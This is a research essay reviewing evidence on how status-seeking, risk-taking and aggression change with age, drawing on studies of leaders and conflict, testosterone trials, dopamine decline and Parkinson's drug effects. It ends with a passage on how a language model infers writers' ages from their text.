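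Party differences could matter a good deal. *Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2019) applied the same method to close presidential elections. It found that electing right-wing candidates made states more aggressive, and that electing candidates from challenger parties made states much more likely to start military disputes, especially in the new leader's first year. If younger candidates more often come from challenger parties, some of the apparent effect of their youth may be due to the change of government. This matters for anyone asking whether ageing makes people less aggressive, but a voter who only wants to know which candidate is more likely to keep the peace can ignore it.

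The decline in conflict with age in personalist regimes may occur because reckless rulers are less likely to stay alive and in power. The rulers who reach 70 could have been relatively cautious at 45. The decline is therefore limited evidence about how disposition changes with age, even though voters don't choose these rulers to deal with a coming war and few people can stop them from acting as they like.

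Other people also behave differently when a ruler is old. Magni Berton and Panel, in *Elderhood and compliance*, studied 149 countries from 1946 to 2001 and found that civil war was less likely under older dictators, but not under older leaders in democracies. They argue that opponents of an old dictator can wait for him to die instead of risking a rebellion. An old dictator could be as ruthless as a young one and still face fewer civil wars.

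Age also affects how much a leader can gain from ambition. In *Old and Young Politicians*, Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano found that among Italian mayors who could run for re-election, younger ones more often timed spending and taxes to influence voters before an election. They think this is probably because younger mayors expect a longer political career and so have more to gain from winning. This fits Carstensen's theory of time horizons, but it would also happen if people's love of power stayed the same with age and mayors simply responded to incentives.

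### Which kinds of status-seeking decline

The best-supported decline is in the wish to be successful and impress others. It appears in the large sample of quiz-takers, and is also supported by the weaker status motives of older Dutch workers and the German decline in self-enhancement. The main evidence against it is the stable achievement values in the Dutch panel, but these probably reflect a broader idea of achievement. The decline is modest, and nobody has shown how much of it is due to ageing rather than differences between generations.

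There is no comparable evidence that people lose the wish to lead. That wish seems to last at least until middle age, when the story-based power motive was strongest in American men, and may grow in people whose work gives them influence.

The desire to dominate others by force or threat may well decline with age, given that older adults are less narcissistic and American murder arrests peak in youth. But this evidence is indirect. So is the fall in conflict after older candidates win, which has several explanations besides a change in the leader's character. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people for decades with a questionnaire that separates the dominance motive from the other two.

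A language model trained on text by older writers may therefore try less to impress people but take charge just as readily.

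## Testosterone across life, and trials that raise it

Many people would say that men calm down with age because they have much less testosterone than when they were young, which is a simpler explanation than any of the theories above. Testosterone is a hormone, made mainly in the testes in men, that deepens the voice and builds muscle at puberty. For this explanation to be right, testosterone would have to fall substantially at the ages when men calm down, and a fall of that size would have to change how they behave.

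### From puberty to old age

Young boys and girls have almost the same tiny amount of testosterone. *Testosterone and Cardiovascular Health* describes a study of people aged 6 to 20 in which the average rose until about age 17 in males and 14 in females. It levelled off at about 18 nanomoles per litre of blood (nmol/L) in males and 1 nmol/L in females.

For the rest of men's lives, *A Validated Age-Related Normative Model for Male Total Testosterone Shows Increasing Variance* (Kelsey, Li and colleagues, 2014) fits a curve of testosterone by age to 10,097 measurements from 13 studies of healthy males.

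| Age | Average (nmol/L) | Range covering 95% of males |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6.9 | 3.0 to 15.3 |
| 19 | 15.4 | 7.2 to 31.1 |
| 40 | 13.0 | 6.6 to 25.3 |
| 60 | 13.0 | 6.0 to 26.9 |
| 80 | 13.2 | 5.6 to 29.1 |

Testosterone peaks at 19, close to the classic peak in arrests, but the rest of its curve fits crime badly. The average 14-year-old has about half as much testosterone as the average 40-year-old, yet English teenagers were most likely to break the law at 14. After 19 the average falls by only 16%, and it stops falling at 40. Levels differ far more among men of the same age. At 19, men at the top of the range have over four times as much as those at the bottom.

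Marriott, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with circulating sex hormones in men*, found an even flatter curve among 21,074 men, with almost no change in testosterone between 17 and 70 and a clear fall only after that. But they compared men of equal weight, and men tend to gain weight as they age. Men with a body mass index of 29.6 had 2.4 nmol/L less testosterone than men with an index of 25.5, which is as much as the average man loses between 19 and 40. For someone 1.8 metres tall, that difference in body mass index is about 13 kg.

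Anyone who favours a hormonal explanation could point instead to free testosterone, the roughly 2% not bound to proteins in the blood. One of these proteins increases with age, so free testosterone can fall while the total stays the same. *Sociodemographic, lifestyle, and medical factors* (2024) found that free testosterone fell steadily from age 17 to 99 in 20,631 men from the same group of studies.

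### Illness, weight and changing times

Researchers who follow the same men find a steeper decline in testosterone than those who compare men of different ages. The Massachusetts Male Aging Study recruited men aged 40 to 70 in the late 1980s and measured them again 7 to 10 years later. *Age trends in the level of serum testosterone and other hormones* (2002) reports that total testosterone fell by 1.6% a year within the same men, but by 0.8% per year of age across the men at the second measurement. Healio's *Generational decline in testosterone levels observed* (2012) reports that with a third round of data, the difference across men was 0.4% per year of age.

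The comparisons disagree because testosterone was also falling over time among men of the same age. In Massachusetts that fall was about 1.2% a year, according to a table in *Secular trends in testosterone*. In the notation of the first section, following a man for a year measures A + P (−1.6%), comparing him with a man one year older measures A − C (−0.4%), and comparing men of the same age in successive years measures P + C (−1.2%). The last two add up to the first.

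This still doesn't determine A, the effect of ageing itself. If changes affecting all ages at once cause the whole 1.2% drift, ageing lowers testosterone by 0.4% a year, or 11% between 40 and 70. If the drift instead arises because each generation has less testosterone than the one before, ageing lowers it by 1.6% a year, or 38% over the same period.

Testosterone has also declined over time outside Massachusetts. *Understanding the Secular Decline in Testosterone* cites an analysis of 1,257 studies, with over a million participants, in which levels fell by 0.56% per calendar year after adjustment for age and method of measurement. Rising obesity is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. *Secular trends in testosterone* lists studies in which the decline disappeared after adjustment for weight (and in one case for health and habits too) in Denmark and in a national American survey.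 It remained in Finland, in Massachusetts and among US Air Force veterans. Mazur, Westerman and Mueller (2013), in *Is Rising Obesity Causing a Secular (Age-Independent) Decline in Testosterone*, followed 991 of these veterans for 20 years and found that levels fell within individuals at least twice as much as comparisons between men of different ages would predict.

Illness also accounts for some of what looks like ageing. Massachusetts men without chronic illness, obesity, heavy drinking or prescription drugs had 10 to 15% more of several male hormones than men with any of these. In newer studies, total testosterone fell by nearer 0.5% a year, according to *Late-Onset Hypogonadism as Primary Testicular Failure*. In South Australian men without chronic illness, it fell by 0.27% a year, too little to distinguish from zero. So a healthy man of 60 may have about as much testosterone as he had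 at 40, and if he has become more cautious since then, falling testosterone is probably not the reason.

### Competition and fatherhood

The way a man lives can also change his testosterone. The biologist John Wingfield and colleagues proposed the challenge hypothesis to explain hormone levels in birds. It holds that testosterone rises when males compete for rank or mates and falls when they care for their young. Scientific American's *Fatherhood, Childcare, and Testosterone* explains that in many bird species whose males help raise chicks, testosterone is high during mating and drops once the chicks need care.

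Men seem to respond in similar ways. *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which men's testosterone rose during competitions, after victories, around an attractive potential partner, and after driving a sports car rather than a family saloon. If the hypothesis is right, a man's testosterone may fall in his thirties because he has stopped competing, rather than the other way round.

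Earlier studies had found lower testosterone in fathers than in childless men, but men with low testosterone might simply have been likelier to settle down. To find out, Gettler, McDade and colleagues (2011), in *Longitudinal evidence that fatherhood decreases testosterone in human males*, measured 624 Filipino men at about 21 and again four and a half years later. Among those who were single and childless at the start, the men with more testosterone were more likely to become fathers with partners. The Los Angeles Times' *Fatherhood depletes testosterone, study finds* gives the changes that followed:

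| Group | Change on waking | Change in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| 257 men who stayed single and childless | −12% | −14% |
| 162 men who became fathers with partners | −26% | −34% |
| Fathers in the first month of their baby's life | −43% | −49% |

The new fathers' morning testosterone ended up about 16% lower than if it had changed as the single men's did. On this rough comparison, having a child made as much difference as ageing from 19 to 40 does for the average man.

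Fathers who spent three or more hours a day on childcare had less testosterone than fathers who spent none. Men's testosterone at 21 did not predict how much childcare they would do as fathers, so low testosterone probably wasn't what made them attentive. When the researchers measured 42 fathers before and after they played with their children, testosterone did not change within an hour, so any effect of childcare must build up more slowly. In Tanzania, Hadza fathers, who help look after their infants, had 30% less testosterone in the morning than childless men. Among the neighbouring Datoga, whose men leave infant care to women, fathers and childless men did not differ.

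These results supply a possible mechanism for Kanazawa and Still's theory that children make men give up competing, but they don't explain why offending falls well before most men become fathers. The effect probably doesn't last into old age either. Testosterone partly recovered after the first month, and the researchers expect it to rise further as children become independent.

The Philippine study also did not measure whether fathers with less testosterone became less competitive. *Testosterone Levels, Challenging Parenting Behavior, and Protective Parenting Behavior* found that first-time fathers with less testosterone were more sensitive to their infants, but the result was exploratory and could not show which caused which.

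### Do men with more testosterone take more risks?

The results of meta-analyses on this question differ slightly. Kurath and Mata (2018), in *Individual differences in risk taking and endogeneous levels of testosterone*, combined results from 9,112 people and found an average correlation of 0.12 between natural testosterone levels and risk-taking, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.16. This correlation accounts for about 1.4% of the differences in risk-taking between people. In a summary for the University of Basel, Mata estimates that at least about 90% of the studies had too few participants to detect an association this weak.

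*Unpacking the Link Between Hormonal Fluctuations and Risk-Taking* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also included experiments and found an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, or a correlation of about 0.11. But *No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion* (Sánchez Rodríguez, Bailo and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.002, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.039.

More than half of the 94 results in that last analysis used the relative lengths of the index and ring fingers instead of measuring testosterone. Some researchers take these lengths as a sign of testosterone exposure before birth, and others consider them worthless. The average was essentially unchanged without these results, so they don't explain the disagreement. A likelier reason is that Kurath and Mata also counted impulsivity and thrill-seeking, while Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues counted only risk preference.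 But Kurath and Mata found no difference between these traits in their own data. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.09 in one kind of measure, choices between lotteries.

Even a correlation of 0.12 might not be causal. Younger men have slightly more testosterone and take more risks, so a study that mixes ages could find a correlation even if testosterone had no effect on risk-taking. The challenge hypothesis also suggests that a life full of rivalry might raise testosterone and separately encourage risk-taking.

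### Status after a single dose

Experimenters can avoid these problems by randomly assigning men to receive testosterone or a placebo. Nave and colleagues gave 125 men a testosterone gel and 118 men a placebo, waited four hours, and asked them to choose between pairs of clothing brands. One brand in each pair had higher status, such as Calvin Klein rather than Levi's, but the two were much closer in perceived quality than in status. Men on testosterone preferred the higher-status brands more than men on the placebo did, by 0.18 standard deviations.

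In a second task, the men rated six products after reading advertisements that presented each one as bringing status, bringing power or being well made. Nave and colleagues defined status as respect and admiration, and power as control over valued resources, so the two roughly match prestige and dominance. Testosterone improved the men's attitudes only toward products advertised as bringing status. The estimated effect for products advertised as bringing power was almost zero (−0.016).

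If this result is right, testosterone makes men want to be admired rather than to be in control. The wish to impress others is also the kind of ambition with the best evidence of a decline with age. But the evidence for the testosterone effect is thin. The two main findings had p-values of 0.04 and 0.02, the effect was weaker when the men said whether they would buy the products and how much they would pay, and none of them had to spend any money.

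### A trial with a thousand men

Other small experiments produced contradictory results. In one, testosterone made men less generous when they proposed how to split money, and in another it made women more generous. In *A Bayesian Modeling Approach to Examine the Role of Testosterone Administration*, Votinov, Knyazeva and colleagues (2022) gave testosterone to 40 men and found that they took more risks when choices involved gains and fewer when they involved losses. Small samples make such results hard to trust, especially when researchers can choose among many ways of analysing the data.

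Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, including Nave, therefore ran a much larger trial, reported in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (2025). They randomly gave half of 1,000 Canadian men aged 18 to 45 a nasal gel containing 11 mg of testosterone and the other half a placebo. Neither the men nor the staff knew who had received which. This dose raises testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80%, and the tasks began after 30 minutes, when the level should have been near its peak. The researchers had published nine hypotheses and their planned tests before looking at any data.

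To measure risk preference, they had each man make 40 choices between a sure sum and a lottery, such as $3 for certain or an even chance of winning $4 or losing $1. To measure willingness to compete, they had the men add up two-digit numbers for two minutes. The men could choose to earn $0.50 per correct answer, or $0.75 per correct answer if they beat an opponent and nothing if they lost. The other tasks involved sharing money with strangers or a food bank.

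| Outcome | Predicted effect | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of risk (model parameter) | Higher | 0.019 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| Dislike of losses (model parameter) | Lower | 0.032 | −0.096 to 0.159 |
| Share choosing to compete | Higher | 1.9 points | −4.1 to 7.9 |
| Offer to a partner who can reject the split | Higher | $0.06 | −0.09 to 0.19 |
| Share of unfair offers rejected | Higher | 1.5 points | −2.6 to 5.6 |
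| Money entrusted to a partner | Lower | $0.08 | −0.24 to 0.39 |
| Share of entrusted money returned | Higher | 0.4 points | −1.5 to 2.2 |
| Gift to a stranger | Lower | −$0.04 | −0.30 to 0.22 |
| Change in the effect of price on donations | Positive | −1.9 | −6.9 to 3.1 |

Every interval includes zero. Testosterone made no difference to how willing the men said they were to take financial risks, rated on the German panel's 0-to-10 scale. It also did not make men with dominant personalities keener to compete.

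The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.23 standard deviations at its strict significance threshold (p < 0.005). An effect of that size is nearly as large as the gap between men and women in self-rated risk-taking, and about as large as the decline over three decades of age. Dreber and colleagues count the trial as strong evidence against any predicted effect on risk-taking above 0.26 standard deviations.

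The trial is weaker evidence against the small effect that Kurath and Mata's correlation would imply. On Kelsey and colleagues' curve, a 60 to 80% rise in testosterone is about one and a half standard deviations. If each standard deviation increased risk-taking by 0.12, the dose should have increased it by about 0.18. The trial's estimate is 0.08, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.21, so an effect of 0.18 remains possible. The trial rules out a large increase in risk-taking from a burst of testosterone, but it could have missed a small one.

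It is also weak evidence about violence, because none of the tasks let the men threaten or hurt anyone. Dreber and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the same kind of dose made men more aggressive, including one that found the effect in dominant and impulsive men. If testosterone does affect dominance, it may do so mainly when somebody provokes a man, and an anonymous sharing game involves little provocation.

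### Months, years and puberty

A dose of testosterone that wears off within hours might not have the effects that years of exposure would. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues describe a trial in which healthy young men received weekly testosterone injections for 28 days while on a severely restricted diet. The injections had no consistent effect on risk-taking, aggression or competition. Dreber and colleagues cite a four-week trial in 200 menopausal women that also found no effect on economic choices. These trials make a slow effect less likely, but a severely restricted diet is an unusual condition under which to study ambition, and four weeks is very short compared with adult life.

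Medical treatment could provide a much better test. Some older men take testosterone for years, and doctors suppress it almost completely in many men with prostate cancer. If testosterone maintains the desire for rank, men who take it should become more competitive than similar men on a placebo, and men whose testosterone is suppressed should lose interest in getting ahead. Results from the cancer patients would be harder to interpret, because just having learned that he might die gives a man other reasons to care less about promotion, as Carstensen's theory predicts.

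Puberty is even harder to study, because researchers can't ethically block it in randomly chosen healthy teenagers. Testosterone might shape the developing brain in ways that last regardless of adult levels. If so, it could help explain why boys become bolder in their teens, but not why men become more careful at 45. Dreber and colleagues mention one study of even earlier exposure, in which testosterone in umbilical cord blood did not predict economic preferences later in life.

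### How much hormones can explain

By a rough calculation, testosterone could account for well under half of the decline in risk-taking, even if Kurath and Mata's correlation were entirely causal. Testosterone falls by about half a standard deviation between 19 and 40 on Kelsey and colleagues' curve. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.12 gives a fall in risk-taking of 0.06 standard deviations. Self-rated willingness to take risks falls by about 0.38 standard deviations between 19 and 70, so testosterone would explain about 15% of the decline if it stayed level after 40. It would explain a little over a third if it kept falling by 0.8% a year until 70, the steeper rate from the two Massachusetts comparisons between ages. The true share is probably smaller, because at least part of the correlation is likely to have other causes.

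Women's willingness to take risks declines with age at practically the same rate as men's, although women have far less testosterone to lose. Testosterone could explain both declines only if small changes in women's levels had the same effect as far larger changes in men's.

Falling testosterone explains age patterns in crime no better. A 16% fall between 19 and 40 is a poor match for the steep drop in American robbery arrests after the teens, and it can't explain why South Koreans are most often arrested for assault in their late forties. Hormones may well help cause fighting in adolescence, but there is little evidence that people later stop fighting because their hormone levels fall.

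## Brain development, dopamine and drugs that change it

Changes in the brain might make people cautious as they age, even if falling testosterone does not. During adolescence, the brain regions that support self-control mature more slowly than those that respond to reward. During adulthood, the brain loses some of its receptors for dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal reward.

### Thrills and self-control from 10 to 30

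Many psychologists think teenagers take risks because two brain systems mature at different speeds. Steinberg set out this account in *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Adolescent Risk-taking*. Around puberty, changes in the dopamine system make young people more eager for rewards, especially when their friends are present, but the prefrontal cortex, which helps people control their impulses, keeps developing into early adulthood.

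If the account is right, sensation seeking (an appetite for thrills and new experiences) should rise then fall with age, while self-regulation (deliberate control of impulses) should rise then level off. In *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking* (2017), Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues tested this in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. They recruited 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 and analysed results from 5,105.

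They measured each trait with a questionnaire and two computer tasks. In one task, participants drove a simulated car to a party. At each yellow light they could stop, which cost three seconds, or drive on and risk a crash, which cost about six. In another, they solved puzzles while the computer timed how long they thought before their first move. These are the averages for three of the six measures:

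| Age | Thrill-seeking statements agreed with | Lights run | Seconds of thought before a hard puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 56% | 42% | 4.4 |
| 12–13 | 57% | 42% | 4.3 |
| 14–15 | 57% | 45% | 5.1 |
| 16–17 | 62% | 42% | 5.3 |
| 18–21 | 62% | 44% | 6.2 |
| 22–25 | 60% | 42% | 6.2 |
| 26–30 | 56% | 39% | 6.5 |

When the researchers combined the measures of each trait, sensation seeking peaked at 19 and self-regulation at 24, with no reliable change in self-regulation after 25. The account predicts this pattern, but the rise and fall in sensation seeking are small. Agreement with thrill-seeking statements drops by about a fifth of a standard deviation between ages 18–21 and 26–30.

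The combined scores may also not measure single traits. The three measures of sensation seeking correlated with one another at only 0.03 to 0.07, and those of self-regulation at 0.04 to 0.08. One measure of sensation seeking was how much participants improved at choosing profitable decks in a card game, which seems closer to learning than to thrill-seeking.

When the researchers analysed each country separately, sensation seeking rose and fell as expected in seven of them. In Jordan it kept rising to age 30, and in Colombia, Cyprus and Sweden it had no clear link with age. Steinberg and colleagues consider the similarities between countries far more striking than the differences. That is fair for self-regulation, which rose with age in nine countries, but it overstates the similarity in sensation seeking.

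That study was cross-sectional, but *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* used repeated measurements of more than 1,100 young people between the ages of 11 and 20. Sensation seeking peaked earlier in this group, at 15. Self-regulation, on a scale from 2 to 8, fell from 6.05 at age 11 to 5.26 at 15 and had only recovered to 5.61 by 20. These results support a mismatch between the two in the mid-teens, but not the idea that self-control improves steadily from childhood.

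### Inexperience and opportunity

Teenagers might also do dangerous things for reasons that have little to do with immature self-control. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* points out that some drink or have sex deliberately and go to great lengths to do so. Others lack the knowledge and experience to appreciate the danger. A new driver who takes an icy bend too fast may not know how badly tyres grip on ice.

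Risk-taking also depends on opportunity. A 17-year-old can often get hold of a car and a 12-year-old usually can't, so reckless driving would increase during the teens even if the brain stayed the same. The simulated car gave everyone the same opportunity, and 10-year-olds ran about as many lights as people in their early twenties. This suggests that much of the increase in real risk-taking between childhood and the late teens comes from having more opportunities.

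Opportunity explains the later decline less well, because a 28-year-old has at least as many chances to speed as an 18-year-old. Experience could explain it, since the 28-year-old may have been driving for ten years. Comparing people who learn to drive at 18 with people who learn at 30 would help settle this. If inexperience is the main problem, both groups should be about equally dangerous in their first year.

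Steinberg and colleagues accept that surroundings strongly affect what teenagers do, because rates of risky behaviour differ so much between countries. Their account is compatible with the low rate of assault among South Korean teenagers. But it can't explain why people become more cautious between 30 and 60, because self-regulation stops improving in the mid-twenties.

### Dopamine loss in adulthood

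Dopamine could help explain the later change. Brain cells that produce dopamine release more of it when a reward is better than expected, which helps a person or animal learn what is worth doing. Dopamine also affects behaviour immediately, and stimulating these cells makes animals pursue rewards more. Dopamine acts on other cells by attaching to their receptors, which belong to two families, D1 and D2. Proteins called transporters then carry it back into the cells that released it.

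Researchers can estimate how many receptors or transporters a living person has by injecting a weakly radioactive substance that binds to them and scanning the brain. *Reduced dopamine receptors and transporters but not synthesis capacity in normal aging* (Karrer, Josef and colleagues, 2017) combined 95 such studies of 2,611 healthy adults.

| Part of the dopamine system | Average difference per decade of age | Correlation with age |
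|---|---|---|
| D1 receptors | −14.0% | −0.77 |
| D2 receptors | −8.2% | −0.56 |
| Transporters | −8.9% | −0.68 |
| Capacity to make dopamine | −3.7% | −0.06 (no clear link) |

Losing receptors may have a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Older brains seem to make nearly as much dopamine as younger ones, and it may stay active for longer because there are fewer transporters to remove it. Karrer and colleagues think this could partly compensate for the missing receptors. The D1 figure also comes from only 106 people, and few of the studies accounted for the brain's general shrinkage with age.

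All 95 studies were cross-sectional. Karalija, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Dopamine D2 Receptor Changes and Cerebrovascular Health in Aging*, scanned 181 healthy Swedes aged 64 to 68 and rescanned 129 of them five years later. D2 receptors in the striatum, a deep brain region central to reward and movement, declined by roughly 4% per decade, about half the rate the cross-sectional studies imply. Differences between generations could have inflated the earlier estimates, or people may lose receptors faster when they are younger, for which Karrer and colleagues found tentative evidence. The rate of loss also varied considerably among the Swedes, so people of the same age can differ in how much dopamine function they have lost.

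### A gambling game on smartphones

In *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan*, Rutledge, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) looked for signs of dopamine loss in the choices of 25,189 people aged 18 to 69 who played a free smartphone game. Each player made 30 choices between a certain outcome and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. They played for points, not money.

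| What was at stake | Options | Players gambled | Correlation between gambling and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only | A certain gain (such as 45 points), or an even chance of a larger gain (such as 95) or nothing | 69% of the time | −0.103 |
| Gains and losses | No change, or an even chance of a gain or a loss | 67% | 0.024 |
| Losses only | A certain loss, or an even chance of a larger loss or nothing | 56% | −0.010 (no clear link) |

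Older players took fewer risks only when a gamble carried no possible loss. Players chose these gambles less often in each successive age group, and the oldest group chose them 8% less than the youngest. The decline was similar in Britain and the United States, and among people with and without degrees. When similar options came up twice, players of all ages made the same choice about 70% of the time, so the older players were no more erratic.

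This matches the meta-analysis of lottery choices, in which older people were more cautious only when the choices involved gains and no losses. *Age-dependent Pavlovian biases influence motor decision-making* found a similar difference in another task, where gambling correlated more strongly with age for rewards (−0.186) than for punishments (−0.053).

Rutledge and colleagues asked whether older players valued the outcomes differently or felt less drawn to gambling for a reward. In a standard economic model, a gain of V points is worth V^α to a player. If α is below 1, doubling a prize less than doubles its value, so the player tends to prefer a sure gain. A second parameter, λ, multiplies the value of losses, so a player with a high λ avoids gambles that could end in a loss. In the model, the better a gamble is compared with the alternative, the more often a player takes it.

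They also included β, an attraction to gambling for gains that doesn't depend on the options' values. They call it "Pavlovian" because it resembles an automatic response to the prospect of reward. When β is positive, a player who would gamble with probability p based on the values alone instead gambles with probability β + (1 − β)p.

Suppose β is 0.2. A player who would otherwise take a gamble 40% of the time now takes it 52% of the time. If the gamble is so bad that the player would otherwise take it only 2% of the time, the attraction makes the player take it about 22% of the time. A player with a high α but no such attraction would also gamble often when the options were close in value, but would almost never take the bad gamble, so the researchers can estimate α and β separately from the same person's choices. The dislike of losses, λ, has no effect when only gains are at stake, so it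 can't explain why older players gambled less for gains.

Attraction to gambling fell more clearly with age than the other parameters did. Its correlation with age was −0.090 in men and −0.064 in women, compared with −0.034 and −0.024 for α. If anything, dislike of losses decreased slightly.

Rutledge and colleagues point to dopamine because of an earlier experiment in which they gave young volunteers L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine. The volunteers chose 5% more gambles for gains but no more for losses, and β was the only parameter that changed. The dopamine system declines with age, and older players show the reverse of the drug's effect, so dopamine loss is a plausible cause, although the researchers did not measure dopamine in the players.

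But anything else that made winning less exciting could have the same effect. Rutledge and colleagues argue that if older players differed only in being less used to computer games, they would have chosen differently in every kind of trial. That is a good argument against unfamiliarity as the explanation, but people who grew up without such games might also care less about winning points. Giving healthy 70-year-olds L-DOPA or a placebo would test dopamine's role more directly.

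Even if dopamine loss explains the whole decline, it probably has only a small effect on how much people gamble. Age correlates at −0.56 with D2 receptors and at about −0.10 with gambling for gains. If ageing affected gambling only by reducing these receptors, the correlation between receptors and gambling would be about 0.18 (0.10 / 0.56). Differences in receptors would then account for roughly 3% of the differences in gambling between people, or somewhat more after allowing for noise in such a short game.

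### Grey matter and caution

Older people have also lost grey matter, the brain tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies. In *Neuroanatomy accounts for age-related changes in risk preferences*, Grubb, Tymula and colleagues (2016) scanned 52 people aged 18 to 88, had them make 60 choices between a sure $5 and a lottery with a known chance of a prize, and paid each person according to one of the choices. Like Rutledge and colleagues, they modelled the value of a gain V as V^α, and they estimated that α falls from 0.61 at age 21 to 0.42 at 90. With these values, the typical 21-year-old would need an even chance of about $16 to give up the $5, and the typical 90-year-old would need an even chance of about $26.

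Earlier research on young adults had linked caution to less grey matter in part of the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. Grubb and colleagues found the same link across all ages. When their analysis included both age and grey matter, people with less grey matter in this region were still more cautious (p = 0.033), but age no longer predicted caution (p = 0.81).

This does not show that losing grey matter makes people cautious. Age and grey matter were closely related (a correlation of −0.66), so 52 people are too few to separate their effects reliably. Young adults with less grey matter there also tend to be more cautious, so some of the cautious older people may have had less of it all their lives. When Grubb and colleagues searched the whole brain without choosing a region in advance, they found no area with a significant link to risk tolerance, although such searches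 use a strict threshold.

Studies disagree even on the direction of the link. Grubb and colleagues note that theirs is the third independent sample in which people with more grey matter in this region took more risks. But *High Self-Control Reduces Risk Preference* found that, among 99 people, those with more grey matter in a nearby part of the right parietal cortex gambled less. If both results are right, the link between grey matter there and risk-taking must depend on the task or the people.

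Young and old brains may also differ without any visible effect on behaviour. Yu, Mamerow and colleagues (2016), in *Altered Value Coding in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Healthy Older Adults*, scanned 26 young and 27 older adults while they pumped up simulated balloons. The two groups took similar risks, although part of the prefrontal cortex responded differently to value. Many things also go wrong together as a brain ages. Among the Swedes, dopamine receptors declined faster in people with worsening damage to the brain's white matter or falling blood flow, depending on the region. Researchers who measure only one of these changes can mistake it for the cause of an effect that another produced.

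### Patients who start to gamble

Drugs provide better evidence about cause, because they can change how the dopamine system works without changing a person's age or generation. In Parkinson's disease, cells that produce dopamine die and movement becomes increasingly difficult. Doctors treat patients with levodopa (L-DOPA) or with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, problems known as impulse control disorders.

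Researchers interviewed 411 Parkinson's patients, with an average age of 62, every year for up to five years (Corvol 2018, *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*). Among patients with no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never had. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4.8% to 30.0%, because only 55 of the 411 had never taken an agonist.

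Studies that counted patients who had a disorder when they were studied found lower rates but a similar contrast. The largest, which MDedge reported from a medical conference, covered 3,090 patients. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) covered 470 patients in Luxembourg.

| Study and disorder | On agonists | Not on agonists |
|---|---|---|
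| 3,090 patients: any disorder | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 470 patients in Luxembourg: any disorder | 15.4% | 6.9% |

The patients not on agonists may still have been taking levodopa or other drugs, as many people with Parkinson's disease do. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found these disorders in 12.7% of 613 Spanish patients and 1.6% of 179 people of similar age without Parkinson's.

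Rates of impulsive behaviour in Parkinson's patients are hard to compare across studies. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found these disorders in 4% of 217 patients. The European survey *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* used a broader definition and found at least one impulsive behaviour in about 45% of patients. It is more informative to compare patients who take dopamine agonists with those who don't within the same study.

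Doctors did not prescribe agonists at random, so the patients who took one may have already differed from the others. But Corvol also reports that higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders, and that the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking the drug. Pre-existing differences would not easily explain the recovery.

These patients show that a strong appetite for risky rewards can return in old age. If a man of 65 starts betting his savings after his doctor prescribes a dopamine agonist, and stops when he comes off it, then ageing has not destroyed his capacity for reckless reward-seeking. There is no comparable evidence for testosterone, since the trial with a thousand men found no detectable effect on risk-taking.

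These drug effects do not show that normal dopamine loss makes healthy people careful. Caffeine keeps people awake, but a lack of caffeine isn't why they fall asleep at night. An agonist may stimulate receptors far more than they were ever stimulated in youth. Parkinson's disease also damages the dopamine system unevenly, so a dose large enough to restore movement may overstimulate parts of the brain that still work well. Doctors prescribe agonists for restless legs and certain pituitary tumours too (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*). Those patients are a better guide to what the drugs do in people without Parkinson's disease.

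Levodopa, which increases dopamine itself, made the young volunteers gamble slightly more, but Corvol found no strong link between levodopa and impulse control disorders. These results are compatible because choosing 5% more gambles in a game is far from a disorder. They suggest that the disorders are a poor guide to how moderately higher dopamine would affect an ordinary 65-year-old.

Most patients on agonists also have no such disorder at any given time, and personality seems to affect who develops one. The Spanish patients who did were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before their illness, or similar problems earlier in life. For them, the drug may have brought back an old tendency.

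Compulsion also differs from youthful boldness. A patient who can't stop buying shoes or eating at night is not necessarily more willing to take risks in general. None of the four disorders involves threatening people or competing for rank, so a man who gambles away his pension while taking an agonist may be no keener to dominate others than before.

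## What learning from writers of many ages would produce

A base model isn't told its writers' ages, but inferring them can help it predict their words. Training reduces a penalty, which for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that half the people on a forum are students and half are retired, and that the next word after "I'm worried about my" is always "exams" or "pension". Students write "exams" 90% of the time, and retired people write it 10% of the time. A model that ignores age does best by giving each word a probability of 50%, for an average penalty of 1 (using logarithms to base 2). A model that has inferred the writer's group can give the likelier word 90%, which lowers the average penalty to 0.47.

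Minder and colleagues argue that the same is true of personas in general, because a speaker's traits persist and inferring them makes the rest of the text easier to predict. Inferring age should help whenever age predicts something that can't already be predicted from the topic and the earlier words.

### How well writing reveals age

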